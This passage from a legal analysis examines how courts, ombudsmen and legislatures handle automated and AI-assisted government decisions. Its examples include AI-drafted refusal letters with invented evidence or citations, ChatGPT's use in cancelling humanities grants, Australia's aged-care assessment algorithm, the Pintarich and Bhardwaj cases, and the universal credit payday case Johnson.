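But using a model to draft the reasons does not necessarily make them false. If Mrs Pell's officer reads the file, decides that Mrs Pell can afford to repay, dictates the reasons and asks a model to tidy the prose, the letter still contains the officer's reasons. If the model instead produces both the conclusion and the reasons before the officer has opened the file, the officer may, by signing, adopt an argument she never considered.

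The two letters might look identical. A careful letter is now weaker evidence that a person thought about the case, because writing one no longer takes as much effort. An agency may need the officer's own notes or successive drafts to show that the officer did.

Several cases in 2026 involved letters that a human had supposedly checked. In February, Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist, because her duties did not match the work experience she claimed. The duties listed in the letter included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had neither done nor claimed to have done. In a disclaimer, the department disclosed that it had used generative AI and stated that an officer had verified all the generated content. Her lawyer asked how anyone could have read the description and believed it matched her. According to *When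 AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), the department reopened the file, so no court ruled on the letter. The department maintains that officers make all refusals themselves.

In Britain, the Home Office refused a Moroccan woman's asylum claim, citing its own July 2021 policy note on protection for women in Morocco. A judge of the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, could find no sign that the note existed and thought the refusal letter had features of AI-generated text (The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*). Whether or not an official used AI, a non-existent document cannot justify the refusal.

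In a case before the Gujarat High Court in India, Devang Yadav, a tax officer on probation, admitted that he had used AI to draft an order against a firm called Faiz Enterprise and had cited judgments that were irrelevant or did not exist. The tax authority told its officers to check every AI-supplied citation against an official source and to record their own reasoning. In August the court set the order aside and warned that any officer who broke these instructions would be in contempt of court, as Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026) reports.

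An official can check a cited judgment in a minute, but may have to read a whole interview to notice that a summary left out the most important answer. In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), the campaign group Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision, to summarise cases and search country information, without telling claimants. It also reports that Home Office experts checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July. The officials who decide the claims may catch some of the mistakes, but if they don't, they could sincerely give reasons based on evidence the claimant never gave.

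The largest American case concerned more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. In 2025, officials from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, gave ChatGPT brief project descriptions, asked whether the projects related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and used its answers to choose grants to terminate. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports that ChatGPT labelled an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union as related to these subjects. The Endowment's chairperson signed the termination notices.

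In May 2026 Judge McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful. The government had argued that any discrimination between viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. She replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and found no meaningful review of whether its rationales made sense (SDNY Blog's *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected*). Her ruling rests on the Constitution and the team's lack of authority, so it does not establish when AI-written reasons are adequate. But the ruling does make it harder for an agency to rely on a model's text and then disown the parts that hurt its case.

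### Does software keep better records than officials?

Sales points out that a properly built system can leave a good audit trail, which would help an agency to give reasons and a reviewer to check them. This is a strong argument for automation when programs follow fixed rules, because they can record every figure, the version of each rule and the order in which they applied the rules. People forget, and in *Pintarich* the court had to reconstruct a tax officer's thinking from his notes and his later account.

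An agency still has to design the log, keep it and be willing to disclose it. The log may also be accurate while the rule it records is wrong. The heating allowance program could record "income before tax: $640; limit: $600; refuse" ten thousand times without anyone comparing the rule with the Act. But once somebody finds the error, the agency can use the log to identify everyone it affected, which is much harder if officials each misread the Act in their own way.

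Machine-learning models are harder to explain because, as Sales points out, their results do not attribute the outcome to particular factors. The agency could record all 300 facts that the hardship model received about Mrs Pell, the version of the model and its rating of "low". It could then reproduce the rating whenever a court asked, but still not know why the model gave it.

It could learn something by changing one fact at a time. It might find, for example, that the rating rises to "medium" if Mrs Pell has $200 less in savings, or if she lives in another postcode. These results would help her dispute the rating, but they are incomplete, because a model may respond to combinations of facts that no such test covers. Asking a language model to explain its own answer is no more reliable, since it can produce a plausible account that omits whatever determined the result.

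The experiment might also reveal a factor the agency cannot defend. A postcode may predict hardship quite well across thousands of pensioners, but it is a poor reason to conclude that Mrs Pell can afford to repay $1,200. If the officer relied on the rating, she cannot fix the letter by writing about savings instead of the postcode. She would have to consider Mrs Pell's savings, rent and funeral bill before deciding, and reach a conclusion she could defend without the rating.

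Justice Michelle Gordon of Australia's High Court included the capacity to give intelligible reasons in a checklist for any use of AI in public decisions (Gordon (2026), in *Opening Remarks*). Her speech was not a ruling, and Australian law would not always require such reasons. But an agency that must give reasons should check, before buying a model, whether it can produce them. If it cannot, it could choose a simpler model whose steps it can follow, or use the complex one only to decide which files an official reads first.

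## Can a later human review repair the decision?

Suppose Mrs Pell asks for an internal review of the $1,200 demand. An official will then have the payslip, the Act and her account together for the first time. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewer confirms the old decision or makes a new one.

The reason is clearer if Mrs Pell instead took home $700 a week, so that she was over the limit and was actually overpaid $1,200. The program demands the money in March, before any official has looked at the case, and in April the agency takes it from her tax refund. In June the reviewer, a senior officer with the Director's delegated power, hears Mrs Pell's side, considers the funeral and concludes that she must repay.

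In Australian law, a reviewer who only confirms the March demand leaves it in place without giving it the authority it lacked. If she replaces it with her own decision, the agency has a lawful decision from June, but that does not make the March demand lawful from the start. Although the agency may now be able to justify keeping the money, nobody had lawfully decided that Mrs Pell owed anything when it took the refund in April. Reviewers have no general power to declare earlier acts lawful, although a parliament may.

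The form may not show which of these the reviewer did, because an official who writes "affirmed" may have considered everything again from the start. A reviewer who agrees with the result but doubts that the first decision was valid would be wise to set that decision aside and make the same one again in her own name.

### Reviewing a decision that has no legal force

If the law treats an invalid decision as having no force, a tribunal seems to have nothing to review. The Collector of Customs made this argument in the Australian case of *Brian Lawlor* (1979), after the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside the Collector's revocation of a company's customs warehouse licence. The tribunal had found that the Collector had no power to revoke the licence. The Collector argued that the tribunal could review only decisions that the legislation authorised.

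The Full Court of the Federal Court rejected this. For the tribunal's purposes, a decision counted if somebody had in fact made it and had claimed to make it under the legislation, whether or not it was legally effective. Otherwise tribunals could correct an agency's small mistakes but not its worst ones, and a person whose licence an official had revoked without the power to do so would have to pay for a court case.

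It is less certain that the case covers a program, because the Collector was a person who had made up his mind. In *Pintarich*, the court held that a computer-generated letter did not record a decision because no official had reached a conclusion. An agency could use that reasoning to argue that its program never made a decision "in fact". A deeming provision should defeat the argument. Without one, a tribunal might still infer a decision from the fact that the agency sent a demand under the Act and collected the money. That answer seems right, but it is closer to Justice Kerr's dissent in *Pintarich* than to the majority's view.

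### When an agency may decide again

An agency that discovers its own mistake may want to correct it without waiting for a tribunal. Officials often cannot reopen a valid decision unless the legislation allows it, and they sometimes believe that this applies to every decision. The High Court of Australia considered invalid decisions in *Bhardwaj* (2002).

The immigration department had cancelled Mr Bhardwaj's student visa, and a tribunal was to hear his challenge on 15 September 1998. The evening before, his adviser faxed the tribunal to say that Mr Bhardwaj was ill and ask for another date. The member deciding the case did not see the fax and ruled against him the next day. When the tribunal realised what had happened, it gave him a hearing, accepted his explanation and ruled in his favour. The minister argued that the tribunal had used up its power with the first ruling.

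The High Court disagreed by six judges to one. The tribunal had made a jurisdictional error by denying Mr Bhardwaj a hearing, so it had not yet done what the statute required and could still do it. Two of the judges wrote that a decision made with such an error is, in law, "no decision at all".

*Bhardwaj* is the most useful Australian authority for an agency that wants to correct an automated decision. If a program refused Mrs Pell's write-off without anyone considering hardship, a delegate can treat the refusal as having no effect and consider the matter properly, without waiting for her to sue. The agency does this at its own risk, because only a court can rule conclusively that the refusal was invalid. If a court later finds that the refusal was valid, the second decision may have no legal force. In *Jadwan* (2003), the Full Federal Court warned against reading *Bhardwaj* to mean that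 an invalid decision never has any consequences, since whether it does depends on the statute.

An agency will usually take that risk more readily when the new decision favours the person, who is unlikely to challenge it. If it replaces a mistaken waiver with a demand for payment, it can expect a legal challenge like Mr Pintarich's.

### A fair appeal after an unfair start

*Calvin v Carr* (1979) deals with a person who had an unfair first hearing and then a fair appeal. It came from New South Wales to the Privy Council in London, which then still heard some Australian appeals. Mr Calvin part-owned a racehorse that finished fourth. Racing stewards decided that the horse had not run on its merits and that he was partly responsible, and disqualified him for a year. He appealed to the committee of the Australian Jockey Club, which heard the evidence again and reached the same conclusion.

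The Privy Council assumed that the stewards had treated Mr Calvin unfairly, but ruled against him because his appeal had made up for it. It declined to set a single rule for all cases. Members of a social club have usually agreed to rules under which a full rehearing replaces the first hearing. In other settings, perhaps including some expulsions from trade unions, a person is entitled to a fair hearing at both stages. In cases between these extremes, including Mr Calvin's, a court asks whether the process as a whole produced a fair result by fair methods.

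An English judge had taken the opposing view a few years earlier, asking why a union member entitled to a fair trial and an appeal should have to accept "an unjust trial and a fair appeal". If the appeal is the member's only fair hearing, there is no second chance if it goes wrong. The first decision may also influence even a conscientious reviewer. The Privy Council thought this view too broad as a general rule, and it probably is too broad for benefits decisions. An agency that makes millions of small decisions will make some of them unfairly, and a quick, full review helps the person affected more than a ruling that the whole process must start again.

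But the review must actually be full. If Mrs Pell's reviewer shows her the employer's wage record, listens to her explanation and decides the case afresh before the agency collects anything, the review can make up for the missing notice. Checking only whether the program followed its own rules is not enough. Even a full review cannot undo some of the harm done in the meantime. A pensioner whose heating allowance stopped in June has been cold all winter by the time she wins in September.

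### Power that the reviewer does not have

These cases are more helpful where the first decision-maker had the power to decide but used it badly than where nobody had the power. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal could generally exercise only the powers and discretions that the legislation gave to the original decision-maker. In *Brian Lawlor*, the tribunal could set aside the revocation of the warehouse licence, but it could not itself revoke the licence on a ground that the Collector had no power to use.

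Whether a reviewer can supply the missing authority depends on why it is missing. If the Act gives the Director power to recover a debt and the only problem is that a program acted instead, a reviewer who holds the Director's power can make the decision that nobody made. If the Act creates no debt, as when Robodebt calculated debts from averaged income, the reviewer can only cancel the demand or look for evidence of a different debt. An internal reviewer may also lack delegated power. The heating allowance Act allows only senior officers to hold that power, so a junior reviewer who confirms Mrs Pell's debt makes a second unauthorised decision, however careful the review.

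### The date on which a new decision starts

When Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal substituted its own decision for an official's, the new decision had effect from the day the old one took effect, unless the tribunal ordered otherwise. For most purposes, the law also treated the new decision as the official's (*Administrative Appeals Tribunal Act 1975*, section 43(6)). The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the older tribunal in October 2024, works under a similar rule.

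The date from which a new decision applies can make a large difference to what a person receives. Suppose the program wrongly stops Mrs Pell's payment of $40 a week and a tribunal restores it 26 weeks later. She receives $1,040 in arrears if the new decision applies from the original date, but nothing for those 26 weeks if it applies only from the day of the hearing.

In Australia, a person who asks for a review of a social security payment decision more than 13 weeks after receiving notice of it can generally benefit from a favourable new decision only from the day they asked. Under such a rule, if Mrs Pell had waited until week 20 to ask, she would receive six weeks' arrears, or $240, and lose $800 to which she had been entitled.

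Backdating comes close to making the first decision lawful from the start, but the old decision does not become valid. The tribunal's decision operates from the earlier date instead. If the tribunal finds that Mrs Pell did owe $1,200, the agency could argue that the backdated decision also justifies taking her refund in April. That argument might succeed, because the backdated decision would mean she owed the debt in April. The agency would still have taken the money without first giving her notice or a hearing. A fresh decision under *Bhardwaj* would support the argument less well, because it normally operates from the day it is made, unless the Act under which the agency decides allows an earlier date.

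### Mr D's bridging visa

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes a case in which the law allowed officials to repair an automated decision, but for over two months they would not check it. Mr D was living in Australia with his wife and two children on a bridging visa, which let him stay while his application for a protection visa was pending. The Department of Home Affairs refused him protection, and he went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal.

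The tribunal sent Mr D's case to its General Division and his family's to its Migration and Refugee Division, and declined his request to hear them together. The General Division set aside the refusal and told the Department to reconsider. Three months later, the Migration and Refugee Division sent his wife's application back too, but said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D because the General Division had already decided his case.

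An entry in the Department's records left out that explanation and recorded only that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. In October 2023 the computer cancelled Mr D's bridging visa under a regulation about people who had not properly applied for review, even though he had applied properly and won.

Mr D's lawyer sent the Department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. The Department told Mr D to apply for one. It rejected his first application as invalid, wrongly saying that he had no visa application still to be decided. It rejected the second because nobody had revoked the cancellation. The Department itself should have revoked it, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that it already held all the information it needed.

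Meanwhile, Mr D's employer had suspended him, and the family had no income. When he complained, the Department replied that a decision "cannot be reviewed" once made, and that he should not keep complaining. The third application succeeded. He then received a message that his visa status had "been corrected" and that the Department trusted this resolved the matter.

The officials were wrong to think they could do nothing. *Bhardwaj* would have given them a good basis for disregarding a cancellation that the regulation did not authorise. They might not have needed that case. The Department's reply to the Ombudsman described the visa as "ceasing". If the regulation ended a visa only when an application for review was defective, and Mr D's application was not, arguably his visa never ended and only the Department's record was wrong.

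Several people handled the case after the computer did, and at least two of them made decisions about it. They treated the entry on the screen as fact, although Mr D was disputing it. The Ombudsman concluded that the Department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably, and made six recommendations, including that it apologise, tell Mr D how to seek compensation and find out why the correction took so long. The Department agreed to all six. It had not previously told Mr D about the compensation scheme, but said that its website had information about it.

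### A tool that assessors may not override

Older Australians who dispute their home care funding have the opposite problem from Mr D. Officials are willing to review the result, but they have little legal power to change it.

Support at Home is a federal programme that pays for services to help older people keep living at home. It began on 1 November 2025, when the Aged Care Act 2024 took effect. Internal documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law set out the legal basis of its decisions. Under section 65 of the Act, an official called an assessment delegate approves a person's access to services. Under section 78, the delegate decides the person's classification, which fixes the level of funding. The delegate must follow the criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe, and section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules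 2025 sets the criteria for each level.

An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then takes into account what the person can do, how well their existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than others like it. A separate algorithm sets their priority for a place. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the tool as rules-based, and it is much simpler than a machine-learning model that keeps revising itself.

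In late October 2025, the Department told assessment organisations that assessors must accept the tool's result for ongoing home support. Assessors could still override it to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, but could not move somebody from level 3 to level 4. A list of prepared questions and answers included the question of how anyone could know the algorithm's result was right if assessors could no longer use their clinical judgement. The answer cited the data behind the algorithm and the judgement assessors use when filling in the form.

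The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that Senator David Pocock asked at a Senate inquiry what purpose the delegates served if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an official from the Department, replied that they checked that the assessor had filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represent the person. Assessors can also type notes in their own words, but the algorithm does not use them. The notes help the assessor write a support plan after the algorithm has set the funding.

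The legislation appears to have given the delegate no discretion over the level, so there is none to fetter. The law limits the human check, which is why the assessors may look as if they are rubber-stamping a computer's output. That legal limit also distinguishes the tool from Robodebt, where income averaging contradicted the Act.

The Department's position may still have a weak point. According to an internal email from October 2025, the Rules spell out the first two layers of the algorithm, but the equations for the compounding factors "are not specified in the Rules". The Act requires delegates to follow what the rules prescribe, so a person whose level depended on those equations could argue that no rule prescribes them. The Department might answer that the Rules refer to the method adequately, and the email notes that the algorithm for residential care funding takes the same approach.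 The answer depends on the exact wording of section 81-10, and a reviewer's agreement with the tool would not settle it.

### The case for consistency

The Department had a serious reason for removing the override. Greg Pugh, one of its senior officials, told the Senate inquiry that the old system gave assessors so much discretion that people with similar needs received very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors nationally placed roughly 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at level 4, but in some jurisdictions the figure was as high as 60 per cent. Pugh also argued that some people received more than they needed, and $4 billion in unspent funds built up in the old programme.

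Differences in age or health might explain part of the gap, but a range that wide suggests assessors applied different standards. Money is limited, so a generous assessor in one town may leave less for people elsewhere. An override would bring back some of this variation and tend to favour people with persuasive relatives or sympathetic assessors.

Consistency is worth less if the tool is consistently wrong about some conditions. The evidence on this is incomplete. The Department built the algorithm on data from about 22,000 assessments in a 2023 trial. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the trial data, mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments without determining the funding. It said its opinion had an important limitation, which was that a human might still make the final decision. Its brief did not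 include assessing whether the system was good enough to work without that human. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the scales for incontinence or for depression in old age, probably because few met the conditions for using them, so the trial produced little data on those problems.

The Medical Republic reports that assessors could still override the tool in a small 2022 trial, in which actors played the older people. According to the Aged Care Guide, officials told the Senate that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its rollout. The Department later said that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm.

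The assessment still depends on human judgement, even without the override. An assessor has to decide whether a woman who can dress herself on good days counts as able to dress. About 24 per cent of assessments take place by telephone. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the Department has attributed inappropriate results to the assessors. If the Department is right, people with the same needs may still receive different levels of funding because assessors answer the questions differently.

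### What a reviewer can change

A person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days after receiving notice of it to ask the Department for a review. By early 2026 the Department had registered about 800 requests for internal review of assessment decisions under the new Act. It had finalised 181 of them and made a different decision in 24 (13 per cent of those finalised).

Figures that the Aged Care Guide published later, when a bill to restore the override was before the Senate, are more favourable to applicants.

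| Outcome of review | Number |
|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 |
| Varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59 per cent of the decisions that they either affirmed or changed, but only 24 per cent of all 541 cases in the table. The early figure of 13 per cent may have included withdrawn cases, so 24 per cent is probably the safer comparison. The success rate rose by either measure, and review was clearly of some use.

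The figures do not show why reviewers changed those decisions. Most likely, they corrected the answers in the tool, or obtained new ones, and ran the algorithm again. Suppose an 84-year-old man's wife lifts him out of bed each morning. The assessor records that he has the help he needs, but adds a note that his wife will soon have back surgery. The algorithm does not use the note and gives him level 3. If the reviewer can properly change the answer about existing help, the level may rise. If every answer is accurate and the result still seems far too low, the reviewer is in the same position as the assessor.

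A tribunal would also have to apply the Rules. It could correct a wrong answer on the form, but where the Rules allow only one level, it could not choose another. Someone who answered accurately but wants a different result would have to challenge the Rules, or the Department's reading of them, in court.

The 215 withdrawals are harder to interpret. Some people may have received a better classification another way, and others may have given up or died. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) raised the question of whether review was accessible and effective when people's circumstances changed. If someone's illness progresses quickly, a classification that was correct in April may be wrong by the time a reviewer reads it in July.

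### Parliament and the override

In February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, in Parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Rae has rejected the comparison with Robodebt and argued that the new system is faster and fairer, and that qualified assessors carry out the wider process.

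In July the Senate passed the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026, which the Coalition, the Greens and Senator Pocock co-sponsored. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* explains that the bill would have let qualified assessors overturn the assessment tool's result if they believed it had underestimated a person's needs or priority. The bill would also have required clearer decision notices and allowed backdated reassessments for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025.

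The bill would have let assessors override the tool only when its result was too low. This would have protected people from losing care at an assessor's whim, but it would have raised costs and left unanswered the Department's complaint that assessors used to be too generous. Letting assessors override the tool in both directions, with written reasons and checks on how often each assessor did so, might have addressed more of that complaint.

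The House of Representatives rejected the bill, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate backs call to scrap aged care assessment tool*. In August the Senate passed a non-binding motion calling on the government to abolish the tool. By then the government had promised a way to escalate particularly complex cases. It had also made special arrangements for people with motor neurone disease, which the opposition took as an admission that the tool did not work.

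In a report on 26 October, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the Department had administered the system unreasonably and that current law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but it was unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce anyone's result. The earlier trials and consultations had involved previous versions of the tool and the legislation. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so it is not evidence that most people received too little.

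The Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let delegates substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The Department "noted" the recommendation but did not accept it, and referred to its narrower plan for complex cases. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's interim report in November also called for legislation to allow an override.

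The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. The new route will help only if the reviewer has legal power to depart from the algorithm. If section 81-10 still allows only one level for each set of answers, a more senior official who studies the case for longer will have to reach the same result. Who decides that a case is exceptional will also matter, because an assessor who has met the person can recognise an unusual combination of problems more easily than an official who sees only the score.

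### People who never ask

The minister put the number of assessments in the first half of 2026 at about 250,000. By early 2026, about 800 people had asked for a review. Even if ten times that many had asked in the first half of the year, they would have been about 3 per cent of those assessed.

Silence is poor evidence that a decision was right, although some of the people who did not ask for a review were no doubt satisfied. When Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed about 70 per cent of them. To ask for a review, a person has to open the letter, suspect a mistake, and find the energy to dispute it before the deadline. Someone who needs help at home because of dementia may be unable to do any of this. Patricia Sparrow, chief executive of the Council on the Ageing, argued that older people should not have to prove that an assessment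 is wrong.

Review also corrects only one case at a time. If Mrs Pell's reviewer notices that the program used her income before tax, he can cancel her debt, but the program will keep sending other people false demands based on the same error. Australian tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts calculated by averaging income while Robodebt continued. In its report on the unlawful cancellation of job seekers' payments, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that agencies find and correct such errors quickly without waiting for complaints (*Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF*, 2025).

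An agency can often find the other people affected by an error more easily when a program made the decisions than when officials did, because the program made the same mistake every time. Once Mrs Pell's reviewer has found the error, the agency could search its records for pensioners with less than $600 after tax and more than $600 before tax, and list those who may have received a false demand. The reviewer needs a way to report the error to someone who can order that search, stop the program and write to everyone on the list, including those who have already paid.

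## What can a court do about an unlawful automated decision?

If nobody at the agency stops the program, Mrs Pell can ask a court to intervene. A court in judicial review can cancel an unlawful decision, but it usually leaves the agency to decide again. What she challenges partly determines how much her case helps the other people who received false demands.

### One letter, one rule or the whole system

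She could challenge only the $1,200 demand against her. The court would then compare one letter and one payslip with the Act. She could instead challenge the program's rule that income means income before tax. She could also challenge the system as a whole, for example by arguing that the hardship model rates too many widows' hardship as "low".

In *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021), the UK Supreme Court set out a test for whether a policy is unlawful. Sales, who co-wrote the judgment, summarised the test in his November 2025 lecture to government lawyers. A policy is unlawful if a court can see from the outset that it will lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. A general risk of unfairness is not enough. The court did not want judges to do statistical exercises to decide how much risk is too much.

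The tax rule would fail this test because it affects, without exception, every pensioner who earns more than $600 before tax and less than $600 after it. The hardship model would be harder to challenge. If it were wrong in 15 per cent of cases, nobody could tell in advance which ones, and the judge would have to decide whether 15 per cent is too many. The Idaho court that struck down an unreliable budget program was willing to make that kind of judgement, but it was applying the US Constitution.

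In England, if the officers who sign off decisions are free to reject the model's rating, the agency can argue that the system is capable of operating lawfully. That is a fair defence if the officers have the time and information to disagree, but it does not protect any particular refusal that an officer approved without thinking.

Australian claimants may be unable to challenge a computer's output under the 1977 Act, because *Pintarich* suggests that it may not be a "decision" that a court can review. Johnson and Harradine call the prospects of overcoming this obstacle "not promising", and note that nobody has yet tested the alternative of seeking review under the Constitution. They add that even a successful claim does little to fix systemic faults.

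### Finding out what the program did

Courts in England normally decide judicial reviews on written evidence. They seldom hear witnesses, admit expert evidence or order an agency to hand over documents. Instead they rely on the duty of candour, which requires the agency to explain the relevant facts fully, including those that hurt its case. A claimant must bring the claim promptly, and within three months at most.

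This works fairly well when the dispute is about a minister's letter. To challenge the hardship model, Mrs Pell would have to find out about it, obtain its test results and perhaps its code, and find an expert to interpret them, all within three months.

Sales proposes several changes. The duty of candour should apply before the claim begins, because a claimant needs the information to persuade a judge that the case is arguable. Courts should extend the time limit more readily. If the code is commercially sensitive, a judge could restrict it to a small group of lawyers and experts, as already happens in patent cases. Each side's experts might have to answer questions in court. If there are signs of a systemic fault, the agency should have to explain how its system works and what results it produces.

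The last proposal is probably the most valuable, because the agency has information the claimant lacks. But somebody still has to find the first signs of a fault, and a charity that had collected two hundred letters could do that more easily than Mrs Pell. Candour also helps less if the agency bought the software and, as in *Bridges*, cannot get the details from the manufacturer. Sales accepts that expert evidence will be slow and expensive.

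He also suggests that courts group similar claims and decide a pilot case first, and mentions an expert "algorithm commission" to which judges could refer questions about code. The commission could measure how often the hardship model is wrong, but it could not settle how many errors the law should allow, which was the difficulty in *R (A)*.

### Danielle Johnson's paydays

None of these problems arose in the Court of Appeal case *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), because the rule was in published regulations and the claimants could see its effects in their bank accounts.

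Danielle Johnson, a single mother, earned £472 a month as a school dinner lady. She claimed universal credit on 31 August 2017, the day before she started work, so her monthly assessment periods began on the last day of each month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. When a month ended on a weekend or holiday, her wages arrived early and fell into the previous period. The computer then counted two wages in one period and none in another.

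Universal credit falls as earnings rise. Ms Johnson could earn £192 in each period, her "work allowance", before losing anything, and lost 63 pence of benefit for each pound above that. In a period without wages, the allowance was useless. This is what the rule did to a wage of £472 around Easter 2018:

| Assessment period | Paydays in the period | Benefit deducted | Deduction with one wage in each period |
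|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February to 30 March | 28 February, 29 March | £473.76 | £176.40 |
| 31 March to 29 April | None | £0 | £176.40 |
| Both periods | Two | £473.76 | £352.80 |

The early payday cost her £120.96, 63 per cent of the allowance she lost. Somebody with her pay pattern lost four allowances in 2018, which cost them about £484. In three sample periods, she received £386.80 after two wages, £849.92 after one and £916.08 after none. Another claimant, Erin Barrett, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent. A third, Claire Woods, turned down a promotion because two of the higher wages in one period would have left her with no benefit.

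The computer applied the regulations correctly. The lower court had read them as allowing an adjustment. The Court of Appeal disagreed, "with some reluctance", partly because the regulations were designed to let a computer calculate awards without an official's judgement. An official who checked Ms Johnson's award would therefore have had to confirm it.

The remaining argument was that the rule itself was irrational. The Department for Work and Pensions replied that a system for millions of people needs simple rules, and that changing the software would be very expensive. It had already spent £1.3 billion on the computer system and expected to spend another £1 billion. One official estimated that a fix would cost at least about £7.35 million, excluding the cost of delay. Correcting an award by hand would take an hour and a half, and the problem may have affected 85,000 claimants.

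Lady Justice Rose believed that the program could be changed. It only had to detect when a claimant's payday coincided with the end of her assessment period, and count the second wage in the next period. Weekends and bank holidays are predictable years ahead. The Department had amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". In 2012 its officials had told a minister that they were working on a way for the system to flag large changes in earnings. The court held that no reasonable minister would have refused to fix the problem.

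Sales's 2025 lecture, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, concludes from *Johnson* that courts are unlikely to put algorithmic efficiency above claimants' rights. *Fatally upsetting the computer* (Meers) describes the case as a collision between automated processes and the realities of claimants' lives. But automation counted in the Department's favour when the court interpreted the regulations, and Lord Justice Underhill stressed that the outcome depended on the particular facts. The year after *Johnson*, the same court rejected a similar claim in *Pantellerisco* (Hall, *UC*). That claimant earned enough to escape a cap on benefits, but the computer applied the cap because her employer paid her every four weeks instead of monthly. So a claimant probably needs to show harm as arbitrary as Ms Johnson's and seek a remedy as narrow as hers.

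### What the ruling did for other people

A court can quash an unlawful decision, which removes its legal effect, and send the case back for a new one. If it quashed Mrs Pell's demand, a delegate could decide the matter afresh, but running the same program again would only repeat the error.

A court can also make a declaration, which formally states the legal position without ordering anyone to do anything. The judges in *Johnson* chose this remedy. The Upper Tribunal's *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023) explains that they did so because, without the regulations on earnings, universal credit might not have worked at all and Ms Johnson would have been no better off.

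Ministers must obey a declaration, but the Department read this one narrowly. In a written answer carried by Parallel Parliament, it said the judgment did not require a fix by any particular date. New regulations took effect on 16 November 2020 and applied only to the future. According to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), the Department corrected cases like Ms Johnson's where they were reported, so people still had to notice the mistake. When an MP asked about compensation for past losses, the minister began by describing what would happen in future (StreetGuide's *Universal Credit* (2020)).

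A hospital records assistant known as JN received no benefit for four assessment periods in 2020 because of the same fault. A tribunal ruled that she could not rely on *Johnson* because the new regulations did not apply to her periods. In February 2023 the Upper Tribunal reversed this. The declaration in *Johnson* contained no start date, and Judge Wright concluded that it covered decisions at least as far back as those Ms Johnson and the other claimants had challenged. He set aside all four decisions on JN's benefit. He could not calculate the benefit himself because there was no lawful rule to apply, so he sent the case back to the minister.

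Judge Wright also noticed that officials had apparently overridden the computer by hand to correct some of Ms Johnson's awards. Human intervention was therefore possible, but it came after she had won in the High Court, where a judge found the calculation unlawful.

JN was lucky that *Johnson* was a judicial review and not an appeal. Under section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998, a successful appeal often does not help other claimants with earlier periods, but both sides accepted that this rule did not apply to a judicial review like *Johnson*. Even so, JN won more than two and a half years after Ms Johnson did.

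### An algorithm adopted without proper notice

Judges in Arkansas temporarily blocked an algorithm without deciding whether its results were right. The state pays for home care for disabled people through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person needed, but in 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead. Seven people sued, alleging that it had cut their hours by 43 per cent on average. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the state Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them in 2017 and did not require them to appeal to the agency first.

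That order covered only the seven claimants. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the algorithm for everyone until the state adopted it properly. Arkansas law requires an agency to give public notice of a new rule. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the judge found that the department's notice had not mentioned the "specific nature and significance" of the change.

Within days, the Department issued an emergency rule that would have let it use the algorithm without notice. The judge suspended the rule and found the Department in contempt of court (Associated Press, 2018). The state Supreme Court later reversed the contempt finding because the emergency rule had not violated the express terms of the judge's order (Justia, 2019).

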